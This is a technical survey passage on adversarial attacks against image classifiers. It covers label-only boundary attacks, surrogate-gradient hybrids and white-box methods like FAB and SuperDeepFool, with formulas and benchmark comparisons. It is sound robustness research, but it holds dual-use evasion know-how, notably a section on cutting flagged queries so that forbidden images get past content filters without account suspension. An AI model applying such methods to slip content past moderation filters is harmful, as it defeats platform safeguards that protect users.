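For a 224-by-224 image and 100 queries, the estimate's cosine with the normal is 0.02 in the full space. Li and colleagues found spaces with a sixteenth of the dimensions that still contained half of the normal's length. Their formula then gives a cosine of about 0.04, although they put it at 0.06. Choosing a smaller space at random would not help, because n of d dimensions would contain only about √(n/d) of the normal's length, which cancels the gain from reducing the dimension.

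QEBA therefore draws its noise from spaces that are likely to contain much of the gradient. One version draws noise on a coarse grid and interpolates it to full size, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Another keeps only low frequencies, the gradual changes of brightness and colour across an image. A third collects gradients from other models and keeps their main directions. All three found smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump with fewer queries on an undefended ResNet-18, using 50 image pairs each from ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces. They also worked against face-recognition services from Megvii and Microsoft.

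The restriction is a disadvantage when many queries are available. If the boundary is flat and the normal's projection onto the smaller space has half the normal's length, the shortest adversarial perturbation in that space is twice as long as the shortest overall. A smaller space helps an attacker with few queries, but a tester who uses one with many queries may overestimate the model's robustness.

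### Treating the boundary as flat

HopSkipJump steps from its current boundary point, so each perturbation keeps part of the previous one. GeoDA, by Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), starts each search from the original image. It moves along an estimate of the boundary's normal until the label changes, then estimates the normal again at the new boundary point. GeoDA assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the image, so that the shortest perturbation lies along the normal. The method resembles DeepFool's projection onto a flat boundary, except that it estimates the normal from labels instead of computing it from gradients.

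Accuracy is even more important here, because the distance to a flat boundary is 1/c times the minimum along a direction whose cosine with the normal is c. That is about 2.4 times the minimum for a cosine of 0.41 and 15 times for 0.065. To improve accuracy, GeoDA can also draw its samples from low frequencies. Rahmati and colleagues worked out how best to divide the queries among the iterations, and proved that the ℓ2 version converges to the smallest perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded. They describe qFool, an ℓ2 attack from 2019 that also estimates the normal from labels, as a special case of their method.

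### Searching over directions

An attacker can also treat the direction itself as the unknown. For a unit vector v, define

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which label(x + r·v) ≠ y

The attack then looks for the v with the smallest g. OPT introduced this formulation in 2018. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) explains that the losses behind PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack are undefined when the attacker sees only labels, but a binary search can still measure g. OPT changes v slightly, measures g again, and estimates a gradient from the differences, but each measurement takes many queries. In tests by Chen and colleagues on ResNet-50, OPT's median perturbation in untargeted attacks was 13.91 after 5,000 queries, much smaller than the Boundary Attack's, but 5.26 after 20,000, about twice the Boundary Attack's.

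Sign-OPT needs only the sign of each difference. After measuring g(v) once, it tests each changed direction with a single query at that distance. A wrong label there means the boundary is closer in the new direction. The usual procedure adds up 200 random vectors, each multiplied by its sign (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*). Each query again gives one sign for one random vector, so the same limit on accuracy in high dimensions applies.

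Comparisons support this. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump on 200 ImageNet images against an undefended ResNet-50. In the untargeted setting, Sign-OPT's median perturbation after 1,000 queries was 34.9, compared with 23.9 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries the two were nearly equal, at 3.1 and 3.4.

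RayS searches a finite set of directions instead of estimating gradients. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations often change every value by the full amount, up or down, so RayS considers only vectors of plus and minus ones. It starts with all plus ones and measures the distance to the boundary. It then reverses the signs in one half of the vector, keeps the change if the boundary gets closer, and does the same for the other half. Later rounds repeat this with quarters, eighths and so on. Nine rounds test 1,022 blocks, and the blocks in the ninth round contain six values each on CIFAR-10 and 294 on a 224-by-224 image. Large blocks can work because neighbouring values often need the same sign.

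When a block contains values that need opposite signs, their effects partly cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the vector along the pattern of the starting direction instead of into equal parts. They choose that direction from the image's frequencies, without queries. ADBA, another successor to RayS, saves queries by comparing two candidate directions at the same shrinking distance instead of precisely measuring the distance to the boundary along each. Other versions of ray search take directions from a surrogate model.

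Starting from all plus ones works poorly in targeted attacks, since brightening an image rarely moves it into one particular class. In *GuidedRay*'s tests on undefended models, RayS failed on all 1,000 ImageNet images within 5,000 queries. GuidedRay takes its starting signs from the difference between the original and a randomly altered image of the target class, and spends one query on each candidate. It succeeded on 40.2% of the images, or 77.4% when given 30 target-class images, while HopSkipJump succeeded on 35.5%. However, the ImageNet tests allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.2, about 13 times the usual 4/255. On CIFAR-10, with a more realistic limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images, HopSkipJump on 51.8%, RayS on 38.9% and Sign-OPT on 8.0%.

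### Tangents and semicircles

For a given estimate of the normal, the Tangent Attack improves on HopSkipJump's jump. It draws a line from the original that just touches the ball centred at x_t with the jump's length as its radius. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes this as locating an optimal tangent point. In the two-dimensional example, with a jump of length 2 from (3, 4), HopSkipJump reaches a distance of 3.84, while the tangent crosses the boundary at a distance of 3.45.

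SurFree, which Maho introduced in 2021, does not estimate the normal. It picks a random plane through the original and current images and follows a semicircle in that plane, with the line between the two images as its diameter. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the nearest point in that plane, because any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. From (3, 4), the semicircle reaches (3, 0), the exact minimum, in one step. In high dimensions, however, the normal is almost perpendicular to a random plane. When the current distance is ten times the minimum, one such step in 150,528 dimensions typically shortens the perturbation by about 0.03%. SurFree therefore needs many trials, each taking few queries, and it too draws its directions from selected frequencies.

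CGBA combines the semicircle with a plane that contains the estimated normal. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to the original as the current image, so a step can't lengthen the perturbation, and the path always crosses the boundary even where the boundary is strongly curved. On a flat boundary, CGBA improves modestly on HopSkipJump, and the accuracy of the normal matters far more than the path. In the example with a distance of 10 and a minimum of 1, CGBA would reach 2.4 instead of 2.8 with a cosine of 0.41, and 8.4 instead of 8.6 with a cosine of 0.065.

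Khine and colleagues moved CGBA's search into the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that encodes images as shorter lists of numbers and decodes them again. They add only the difference between two decoded images to the original, so the decoder's errors mostly cancel. In untargeted attacks on an undefended vision transformer, the smaller space helped early in the search but hurt later. Their median perturbation was 8.9 after 1,000 queries, against 10.1 for CGBA, but 2.9 after 10,000 queries, against 1.4 for CGBA.

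The published comparisons disagree too much to establish a general ranking. The next table gives median ℓ2 distances for targeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. The 2019 figures come from Chen and colleagues, the 2026 figures from Khine and colleagues, and the rest from Swaminathan and Akgün's *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025).

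| Attack | Year of test | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2019 | 72.0 | 38.8 | not given | 11.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 2025 | 86.8 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 79.6 |
| HopSkipJump | 2026 | 60.6 | 34.5 | 18.2 | not given |
| CGBA | 2025 | 80.7 | 48.7 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| CGBA | 2026 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 74.1 | not given |

HopSkipJump barely reduced the perturbation in the 2025 test, although it had worked well in 2019, and CGBA barely reduced it in 2026. Different image pairs are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap between medians, so differences in code or settings are the more likely cause. A new attack's advantage over these baselines is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it appears.

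### Targeted attacks with a few hundred queries

Estimating a normal is a poor investment when the attacker has only a few hundred queries and starts far from the original. Swaminathan and Akgün's Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) spends its queries on moving instead. It starts from an image of the target class and blends it toward the original, but changes the edges of objects least, because the classifier's label often depends on them. If M is a mask with values near 1 at edges, a step is

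x_new = x_current + α·(x − x_current)·(1 − M)

TEA first applies this to the whole image and then to randomly chosen patches where the two images still differ most. After 25 failures in a row, TEA stops, and CGBA-H, a version of CGBA for targeted attacks, takes over.

On 1,000 ImageNet image pairs and four undefended models, TEA needed 251 queries on average to reduce the starting distance by 60%. The next fastest attack, AHA, which learns from its earlier queries, needed 845. On ResNet-50, TEA's median distance was 46.8 after 500 queries, compared with 68.7 for AHA and 87.7 for HopSkipJump. The lead had mostly disappeared by 20,000 queries, when TEA followed by CGBA-H reached 4.0 and CGBA-H alone reached 4.2.

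A distance of 46.8 is more than 15 times the usual ℓ2 budget. It corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 31 levels on the 256-level scale, which a person would easily see. TEA makes fast progress at first, but the combined attack still needs many thousands of queries to find a small targeted perturbation.

### Queries of unequal cost

When a user tries to get a forbidden picture past a content filter, flagged queries are worse than unflagged ones because they can get the account suspended, but a simple query count treats both the same. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but may suspend an account after five to ten violations. About half the queries in ordinary label-only attacks get the original label, so the filter would flag them. Debenedetti and colleagues had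 designed attacks that minimise only flagged queries, but these can make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. At X's posting limit, making a million queries in one day would take about 400 accounts.

Salmani and colleagues instead minimise the total cost when a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one. They change two parts of existing attacks. One is the binary search, which now tests a point 1/(c+1) of the way from the wrong-label end instead of the midpoint. With c = 9, this point is a tenth of the way along, so nine times out of ten the query is unflagged and removes a tenth of the interval. A flagged query removes the other nine tenths. At c = 1,000, an ordinary binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this one.

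The other change is to how the attack estimates the normal. It moves the centre of its random copies away from the original, so that most of them get a wrong label and few are flagged. It then gives the flagged copies more weight. If 90% of the copies are unflagged, each of those gets a weight of 0.1 and each flagged copy gets −0.9, the same ratio that HopSkipJump's variance reduction would give.

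They tested the changes on undefended models with 500 ImageNet images. The table shows one model's median ℓ2 distances before and after both changes. SurFree doesn't estimate the boundary's normal, so only its search changed.

| Attack | c = 2, total cost 10,000 | c = 100, total cost 150,000 | c = 1,000, total cost 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 4.09 / 3.45 | 5.21 / 3.80 | 17.49 / 7.59 |
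| HopSkipJump | 2.24 / 2.13 | 4.66 / 2.16 | 23.72 / 12.28 |
| GeoDA | 2.80 / 2.93 | 4.02 / 2.11 | 10.80 / 5.78 |
| CGBA | 1.21 / 1.15 | 2.22 / 1.58 | 9.97 / 6.23 |

At c = 2 the changes make little difference, and GeoDA does slightly worse. At c = 1,000, where the attacker can make at most 250 flagged queries, the changes shorten the perturbations by 38 to 57%. The shortest median in the table is still 5.78, nearly twice the usual budget of 3.0, so a filter that penalises flagged queries heavily enough still offers some protection.

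## Hybrid attacks that add gradients or substitute models (2019 onward)

Hybrid attacks combine gradients from the target model or a surrogate with a walk along the decision boundary, or with label or score queries. With these gradients, attackers can avoid using most of their queries to estimate the boundary's direction.

### What papers mean by hybrid

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) uses "hybrid" for attacks that combine a surrogate model with queries to the target. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes several hybrids, including Subspace Attack, which uses a surrogate's gradients to choose a smaller space to search.

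The Brendel–Bethge attack of 2019 adds the target's own gradients to the Boundary Attack, so it needs white-box access. The Biased Boundary Attack and Prior-OPT instead use gradients from surrogate models and need only labels from the target. All three try to find the smallest perturbation. Hybrid Batch Attacks, TREMBA and BASES combine surrogates with the target's scores and accept any successful perturbation within a fixed size limit.

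### Walking the boundary with the target's gradients

The Boundary Attack moves from a mislabelled image toward the original in random steps. In 2019, Brendel and colleagues replaced the random steps with calculated ones. Their attack starts from the closest image in the dataset that the network labels differently or, in a targeted attack, from the closest one with the target label. A binary search between this image and the original then finds a point on the boundary.

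Let x be the original, z the current point, and lead(z) the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute lead(z) and its gradient b, which is perpendicular to the boundary.
2. Find the step s that solves: minimise ‖x − z − s‖_p subject to b·s = −lead(z), ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and z + s ∈ [0,1]^d.
3. Move to z + s.

The condition on b·s puts the new point on the linearised boundary. The limit r, called a trust region, keeps the step short enough for the linear approximation to hold. The paper prints the first condition without the minus sign, but a step meeting that condition would double the lead instead of cancelling it. General-purpose solvers were too slow and unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived a fast method for each of the four norms.

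In the earlier example with the original at (0, 0) and the boundary where the first value equals 3, the gradient shows that the boundary is vertical. With steps of at most 2, the attack goes from (3, 4) to (3, 2) and then to (3, 0), the boundary point closest to the original.

The ellipse used to illustrate DeepFool shows why steps need a limit. A search from (3, 1) toward the centre reaches the boundary at (1.66, 0.55). Without a limit, the next step would end at (2.31, 0.07), well outside the ellipse and past (1.91, 0.30), the boundary point nearest the start. With a limit of 0.3, it ends at (1.90, 0.37), close to that nearest point. Unlike DeepFool, this attack minimises the distance to the original at every step.

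Brendel and colleagues tested six networks, five of them with a defence, on 1,000 images each. They ran every attack five times with each of its settings and kept the best result. The table shows the untargeted results for the three networks without any form of adversarial training. DDN is the fast ℓ2 attack by Rony and colleagues.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Brendel–Bethge | Median ℓ2, Carlini–Wagner | Median ℓ2, DDN | Median ℓ2, Brendel–Bethge |
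|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable defence, MNIST | 0.15 | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Distilled, MNIST | 0.1 | 32.1% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The new attack was at least as strong as the others in every comparison, but its advantage varied greatly. The advantage was small on the distilled network. In ℓ2, it was largest on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where the median perturbation was 1.15 for the new attack and 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the medians were 0.40 for the new attack and 0.44 for Carlini and Wagner's.

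Brendel and colleagues called DeepFool much weaker and did not run it. They ran SparseFool, a version of DeepFool that changes few pixels, and it often failed on the defended networks. SparseFool's failures are poor evidence about DeepFool's ℓ2 attack, which had outperformed Carlini and Wagner's on a ResNet-50 in the 2017 comparison.

The clearer gains are in speed and ease of use. The ℓ2 attack came close to its final distance after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's often needed several hundred. Setting the trust region 100 times too large or too small worsened its results by less than 15%, while setting the learning rate in Carlini and Wagner's attack only ten times too large or too small worsened that attack's results by almost 50%. Brendel and colleagues also argue that gradients are most reliable near the boundary, where their attack spends nearly all its time. An attack that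 starts at the original image may first have to cross a region where a defence has masked the gradients.

### How well examples and gradients transfer

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can use a surrogate's, but adversarial examples do not transfer reliably. Suya and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once and aimed for the class to which the target assigned the lowest probability. The resulting examples fooled an undefended target about 63% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 3.4% of the time on ImageNet. With a single ImageNet surrogate, the rate was at most 0.2%.

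An adversarial example that fails to transfer may still be a good starting point for an attack. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) reports that many teams in a 2018 competition started the Boundary Attack from transferred examples, which tend to lie close to the target model's decision boundary.

A surrogate's gradients are less obviously useful. Suya and colleagues found that the gradients of their surrogates and targets were almost perpendicular on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they left gradients out of their method. But in high dimensions, even an almost perpendicular gradient can be much better than a random guess. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 to the target's gradient would be almost 20 times better aligned with it than a typical random direction.

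### A surrogate gradient in the Boundary Attack

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, use a surrogate to choose better sideways steps for the Boundary Attack. They compute the surrogate's gradient slightly closer to the original than the current image, remove the part that points toward or away from the original, and scale the rest to length 1. Then they mix this vector, g, with each random sideways direction η:

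η′ = (1 − w)·η + w·g

Setting w = 0 gives the ordinary Boundary Attack, while setting w = 1 makes every proposal follow the surrogate, with no exploration. Brunner and colleagues found that values up to 0.5 generally work well.

Suppose w is 0.5 and the image is 299 by 299 pixels, so a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.002 with the useful direction. If g has a cosine of 0.1, the mixture's cosine is about 0.07, or 35 times as large as the random direction's. If g is useless, the mixture's cosine is still about 70% of the random direction's, and the attack only slows down, as Brunner and colleagues expected. But if g has a cosine of −0.1, the random direction's cosine is far too small to offset it. If the boundary is flat, nearly every proposal then crosses back to the correct label, and the attack can stall unless it lowers w.

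Their method also uses two kinds of prior knowledge that need no surrogate. It samples smooth noise instead of drawing each pixel value independently, and it changes pixels most where the current image differs most from the original. Brunner and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against an undefended Inception v3. The table gives the share of images whose ℓ2 distance from the original fell below 25.89.

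| Additions to the Boundary Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Surrogate gradient | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| Smooth noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 80% |
| All three | 10% | 48% | 85% |

The surrogate helped least, probably because it resembled the target too little. A direct transfer attack from it succeeded on only 9% of the images. Adding it to the other two lowered the success rate at 10,000 queries from 72% to 69%. In the 2018 competition, where the surrogates were stronger, using them shortened the median perturbation by 37%. The threshold of 25.89 is more than eight times the usual ℓ2 budget, so these success rates measure early progress rather than the distance to the boundary.

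### Surrogate gradients in ray search

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* criticises the Biased Boundary Attack for setting the surrogate's weight by trial and error. The paper's methods extend Sign-OPT, which uses signed random vectors to estimate the gradient of g(v), the distance to the boundary in direction v.

The attacker computes the surrogate's g by binary search, so they can't differentiate it directly. Instead, they find the surrogate's boundary at a distance λ along v, hold λ fixed, and differentiate the correct class's lead at x + λv with respect to v. If turning v slightly raises this lead, the surrogate's boundary is further away in the new direction. The gradient of the lead is therefore proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's g. This calculation requires no queries to the target.

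The simpler of the two methods, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the surrogate's direction p as one more random vector and uses one query to find its sign, which reverses p if it points the wrong way. But p gets the same weight as each random vector, however accurate it is. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 vectors, the estimate's expected cosine with the true gradient is about 0.20 without a surrogate. If p matches the true gradient exactly, the expected cosine falls to 1/√200, or about 0.07, because the other 199 vectors contribute nothing useful but have equal weight. The surrogate helps only when the absolute value of its cosine with the true gradient is between about 0.014 and 0.61.

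Prior-OPT solves this by measuring how useful p is. It first combines the random vectors into a single direction u, then measures the slope of g along both directions:

estimate = [(g(v+σp) − g(v))/σ]·p + [(g(v+σu) − g(v))/σ]·u

where σ is a small number. Each slope requires a binary search, but one surrogate adds only two of them per estimate. If p is useless, its slope is close to zero and it almost disappears from the estimate. If α is the cosine between p and the true gradient, q the number of vectors and d the number of pixel values, the expected squared cosine of the estimate is approximately

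α² + (1 − α²)·2q/(πd)

Since α appears only as a square, a surrogate is equally useful whether it points the right way or the wrong way. For a 224-by-224 colour image and 200 vectors, the estimate's cosine is about 0.03 without a surrogate and 0.10 with α = ±0.1. Sign-OPT would need roughly 2,600 vectors to reach 0.10.

The next table gives mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, against undefended targets.

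| Target | Queries | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, 1 surrogate | Prior-OPT, 2 surrogates | Prior-OPT, 5 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2,000 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2,000 | 53.4 | 39.4 | 18.0 | 12.1 |
| Swin Transformer | 10,000 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

A single ResNet-50 surrogate was enough when the target was a larger ResNet. Against the Swin Transformer, which has a very different architecture, the ResNet-50 made almost no difference after 10,000 queries, but adding a transformer as a second surrogate halved the distance.

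On another transformer, ViT, the ResNet-50 surrogate made the final result slightly worse, with a mean of 5.2 after 10,000 queries against 4.6 for plain Sign-OPT. The extra binary searches use queries even when the surrogate contributes little. The Biased Boundary Attack, with its fixed weight, did much worse with the same surrogate, ending at 9.6, while HopSkipJump reached 5.6 without any surrogate.

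Targeted attacks are harder to guide because a direction that leads to the target class in one network may lead to a different class in another. The attacker then has to compute gradients toward a substitute class. Against ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates ended at a distance of 12.7 from the original images after 20,000 queries, farther than Sign-OPT at 8.3. Prior-Sign-OPT with the same surrogates reached 7.5.

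### Surrogates combined with score queries

Hybrid Batch Attacks, TREMBA and BASES have more information to use, because the target returns scores. All three fix an ℓ∞ budget and stop as soon as an image within it succeeds, without trying to shrink the perturbation. Their results therefore measure how many queries a success takes, but not the distance to the decision boundary.

Suya and colleagues first attack their surrogates and submit the resulting image to the target, which takes one query. If it fails, they use it as the starting point for an ordinary score-based attack, keeping the image within the perturbation budget around the original. In targeted attacks with the score-based method AutoZOOM, this reduced the average number of queries per success from 1,610 to 282 on MNIST and from 1,203 to 276 on CIFAR-10. Images that transferred immediately explain only part of the reduction, since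 the MNIST average still fell from 3,248 to 770 without them. On ImageNet, where few images transferred, the average fell only from 44,354 to 30,089.

Suya and colleagues also retrained the surrogates on the images and labels that the attack had produced. This reduced the number of queries on MNIST from 282 to 194 but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 276 to 459, perhaps because those images were too similar to one another to train on. The "batch" in the name refers to an attacker who needs only some successes and can begin with the easiest images. They ranked images by how quickly the attack fooled the surrogates and by the target's scores. For an attacker who wanted 10 successes from 100 ImageNet images, this ranking saved over 70% of the queries.

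TREMBA, by Huang and Zhang, trains a network to produce perturbations that fool the surrogates. An encoder turns the image into a short code z, and a decoder D turns z into the perturbation ε·tanh(D(z)), which can't exceed the budget ε. The attacker then searches over z instead of the pixels, using the target's scores to estimate which changes help. Most codes already give perturbations that resemble successful ones, so the search needs fewer queries. On ImageNet, with a budget of about 8/255 and one fixed target class, TREMBA succeeded on 98.5% of images against VGG-19 and needed an average of 853 queries, compared with 12,283 for the same kind of search over pixels. The attacker has to train a new generator for each target class.

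*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (BASES; Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) narrows the search further, to just 20 numbers, which are the weights on the losses of 20 surrogate models. It runs PGD on the weighted sum of these losses and submits the result to the target. If the attack fails, BASES tries both a higher and a lower weight for one surrogate, runs PGD again for each, and keeps the version with the better score. Each update takes two queries. In targeted attacks on VGG-19 at 16/255, BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images with an average of 3 queries, while TREMBA needed 92 queries for 89.2%.

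Much of this success comes from transfer. In a test on 100 images, adversarial images made with equally weighted surrogates fooled VGG-19 on the first query 54% of the time, and searching over the weights raised the rate to 96% within 50 queries. The perturbation budget was also four times the usual one for ImageNet. Most of the computation happens on the attacker's computer, where producing a single query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on one graphics card.

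Cai and colleagues adapted BASES to targets that return only labels. They ran the search against VGG-19 as a stand-in, saved the resulting images, and submitted them in order to the real target. This fooled five of six networks almost every time. The exception was a vision transformer, where the success rate rose from 18% to 63%. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer, which again suggests that similarity between surrogate and target matters more than the number of surrogates.

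### Contract And Conquer

Every attack so far can fail without proving anything about the target. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, offer a guarantee of success under certain conditions. Their attack trains its surrogate on the target's answers near the image in question:

1. Query the target on the original and the 299 most similar images from a random pool of 10,000, and train a small surrogate on the answers.
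2. Attack the surrogate within an ℓ∞ distance δ of the original, and submit the result, z_j, to the target.
3. If the target gives z_j the same wrong label as the surrogate, stop. Otherwise, add z_j and the target's answer to the training data.
4. Restrict the next search to points within t·‖z_j − z_{j−1}‖_∞ of z_j, where t is slightly below 1, and train the surrogate again.

As the region shrinks, successive candidates are forced closer together. Suppose the surrogate gives every training image the same label as the target does, scores that label more than 2m above any other class, and has scores that change by at most γ per unit of distance. Once two successive candidates are closer than m/γ, the surrogate must give both the same label. The later candidate fools the surrogate, so this label is wrong. The surrogate learned the earlier candidate's label from the target, so the target must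 have mislabelled that candidate too. This happens after at most about ln(δγ/m)/ln(1/t) rounds.

The proof also assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round, however small the region becomes. This assumption fails if the target labels every image within δ correctly, because the surrogate eventually does the same throughout the small region around the last candidate, and no attack can fool it there. So the proof shows only that an attacker who keeps fooling the surrogates will eventually fool the target, and it can't establish in advance that a target is vulnerable.

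The experiments use too few queries for the bound to mean much. Chistyakova and Pautov set t to 0.99 and allowed 500 queries per ImageNet image, 300 of which went into the first training set. Even at one query per round, the remaining 200 queries shrink the bound on the distance between candidates only to 13% of δ.

In practice, the attack still found smaller perturbations than GeoDA and HopSkipJump. On 100 ImageNet images and an undefended ResNet-50 that returned only labels, its mean ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.153, compared with 0.180 and 0.361 respectively. However, 0.153 is about ten times the usual budget and exceeds the paper's starting search radius of 0.125. The reported 100% success rate therefore includes images with larger perturbations than the method as described should allow.

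### One attack after another

An attacker can also combine complete attacks by passing the result of one to the next. For example, Prior-OPT can start in the direction that PGD finds on a surrogate model. Against ViT, this reduced the mean perturbation from 42.8 to 29.1 after 1,000 queries, but only from 5.2 to 5.0 after 10,000.

Running a second attack after the first doesn't always reduce the perturbation. Chistyakova and Pautov tested PAR, a label-only attack that removes noise from an image patch by patch, on a vision transformer. PAR alone reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 38.8 with 322 queries, while PAR followed by HopSkipJump ended at 56.5 with 500 queries. An attack that keeps the smallest perturbation it has found can't end with a larger one than it started with, so either PAR stopped early in the combined run or HopSkipJump discarded a better result.

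## More accurate white-box searches after DeepFool (2018 onward)

DeepFool's steps don't account for the original image or the limits on pixel values, and its search stops at the first point past the boundary. FAB and SuperDeepFool also project onto a linearised boundary, but they account for the original image. DDN and similar attacks instead adjust the allowed distance, or a penalty on it, during the search. All of them need far fewer gradients than Carlini and Wagner's attack.

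### FAB

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* introduced FAB in 2019 for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Let x be the original image and x_i the current point. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Linearise the boundary with every other class at x_i and pick the nearest, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the valid image on this linearised boundary that is closest to x_i, and the one that is closest to x. Call the two displacements δ_i and δ_orig.
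3. Mix the two results: x_{i+1} = clip( (1 − α)·(x_i + η·δ_i) + α·(x + η·δ_orig) ).
4. If the classifier mislabels x_{i+1}, record it if it is the closest adversarial example so far, then move a tenth of the way back toward x.

The projection in step 2 takes the limits on pixel values into account. Suppose an image has two values, (0.9, 0.5), and the linearised boundary is where they add up to 1.8. DeepFool's projection adds 0.2 to each and gives (1.1, 0.7), which clipping turns into (1, 0.7). These values add up to only 1.7, so the point falls short of the boundary. FAB's projection gives (1, 0.8), the closest valid point on the boundary. For d pixel values, FAB's projection takes about as long as sorting d numbers. If no valid image lies on the linearised boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the box [0,1]^d closest to it.

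The weight α in step 3 controls the pull toward the original:

α = min( ‖δ_i‖ / (‖δ_i‖ + ‖δ_orig‖), α_max )

When x_i is close to the boundary, α is small and FAB relies mostly on the projection from x_i, because the linear approximation is accurate only near x_i. The cap α_max is 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The factor η, 1.05 on these datasets, pushes the point slightly past the boundary, like DeepFool's final multiplication by 1.02.

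The backward step lets the search continue after its first success. In the ellipse example, DeepFool went from (3, 1) to a boundary point at a distance of 1.36, or 1.39 after its final correction, while the true minimum was 1.30. With the settings above, FAB finds its first adversarial point on the third step, at a distance of 1.34. After each success it moves a tenth of the way back toward (3, 1), and it then finds adversarial points at 1.32 and 1.31.

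After the last iteration, FAB uses three forward passes to search the line between the original image and the best adversarial example for a closer one. It can then restart from a random point half as far from the original as the best example found so far.

### Adding the changes one at a time

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* measures the contribution of each change by comparing robustness curves for several versions of FAB on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, in ℓ∞. The pull toward the original improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. Among versions with the backward step, those that also used the pull were stronger, both without restarts and with 100. The complete attack with 100 restarts was the strongest. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

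| Budget | DeepFool | FAB, 1 start | FAB, 10 starts | FAB, 100 starts | PGD, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.9% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| 0.325 | 92.5% | 86.2% | 83.1% | 81.3% | 64.7% |
| 0.35 | 89.8% | 48.7% | 32.0% | 23.8% | 13.8% |

At the largest budget, a single run of FAB fooled the network on more than five times as many images as DeepFool, and restarts made FAB much stronger. PGD was still stronger on this network, so FAB is not always the best ℓ∞ attack, despite its improvements on DeepFool.

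On ordinary networks, the improvement over DeepFool was smaller. FAB's mean ℓ2 perturbation length was 1.00 on MNIST and 0.21 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.13 and 0.28 for DeepFool and 1.01 and 0.21 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. FAB's main advantage over Carlini and Wagner's attack was speed. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with ten restarts took about 20 minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took about an hour. With 100 restarts each, FAB took 3.4 hours to compute the whole robustness curve, while PGD took almost nine hours for five perturbation limits.

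FAB also withstands one form of gradient masking. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant doesn't change FAB's steps, which depend only on the ratio between a score gap and its gradient. The same scaling can weaken PGD on the cross-entropy loss. On one CIFAR-10 network with very large scores, PGD left 90.2% accuracy at 8/255. Dividing the scores by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without adjustment.

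### SuperDeepFool

If a perturbation r is minimal and the boundary is smooth, r must be parallel to the boundary's normal at the point x + r. Otherwise, sliding along the boundary would shorten it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues turned this condition into a projection:

x_new = x + ( (x_i − x)·w / ‖w‖₂² )·w

Here w is the gradient of the score difference at the current point x_i. When x_i lies on the boundary, w is perpendicular to the boundary. The formula keeps the part of the perturbation parallel to w and discards the rest. In the example with a flat boundary where the first value equals 3, it moves the point (3, 4) in one step to (3, 0), the boundary point closest to the original at (0, 0).

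SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, applies this projection once, and repeats both if the projection has restored the original label. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the median ℓ2 length from DeepFool's 0.15 to 0.10, but used 32 gradients instead of 14. Projecting after every DeepFool step reduced it only to 0.13. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that projecting too often undoes DeepFool's progress toward the boundary.

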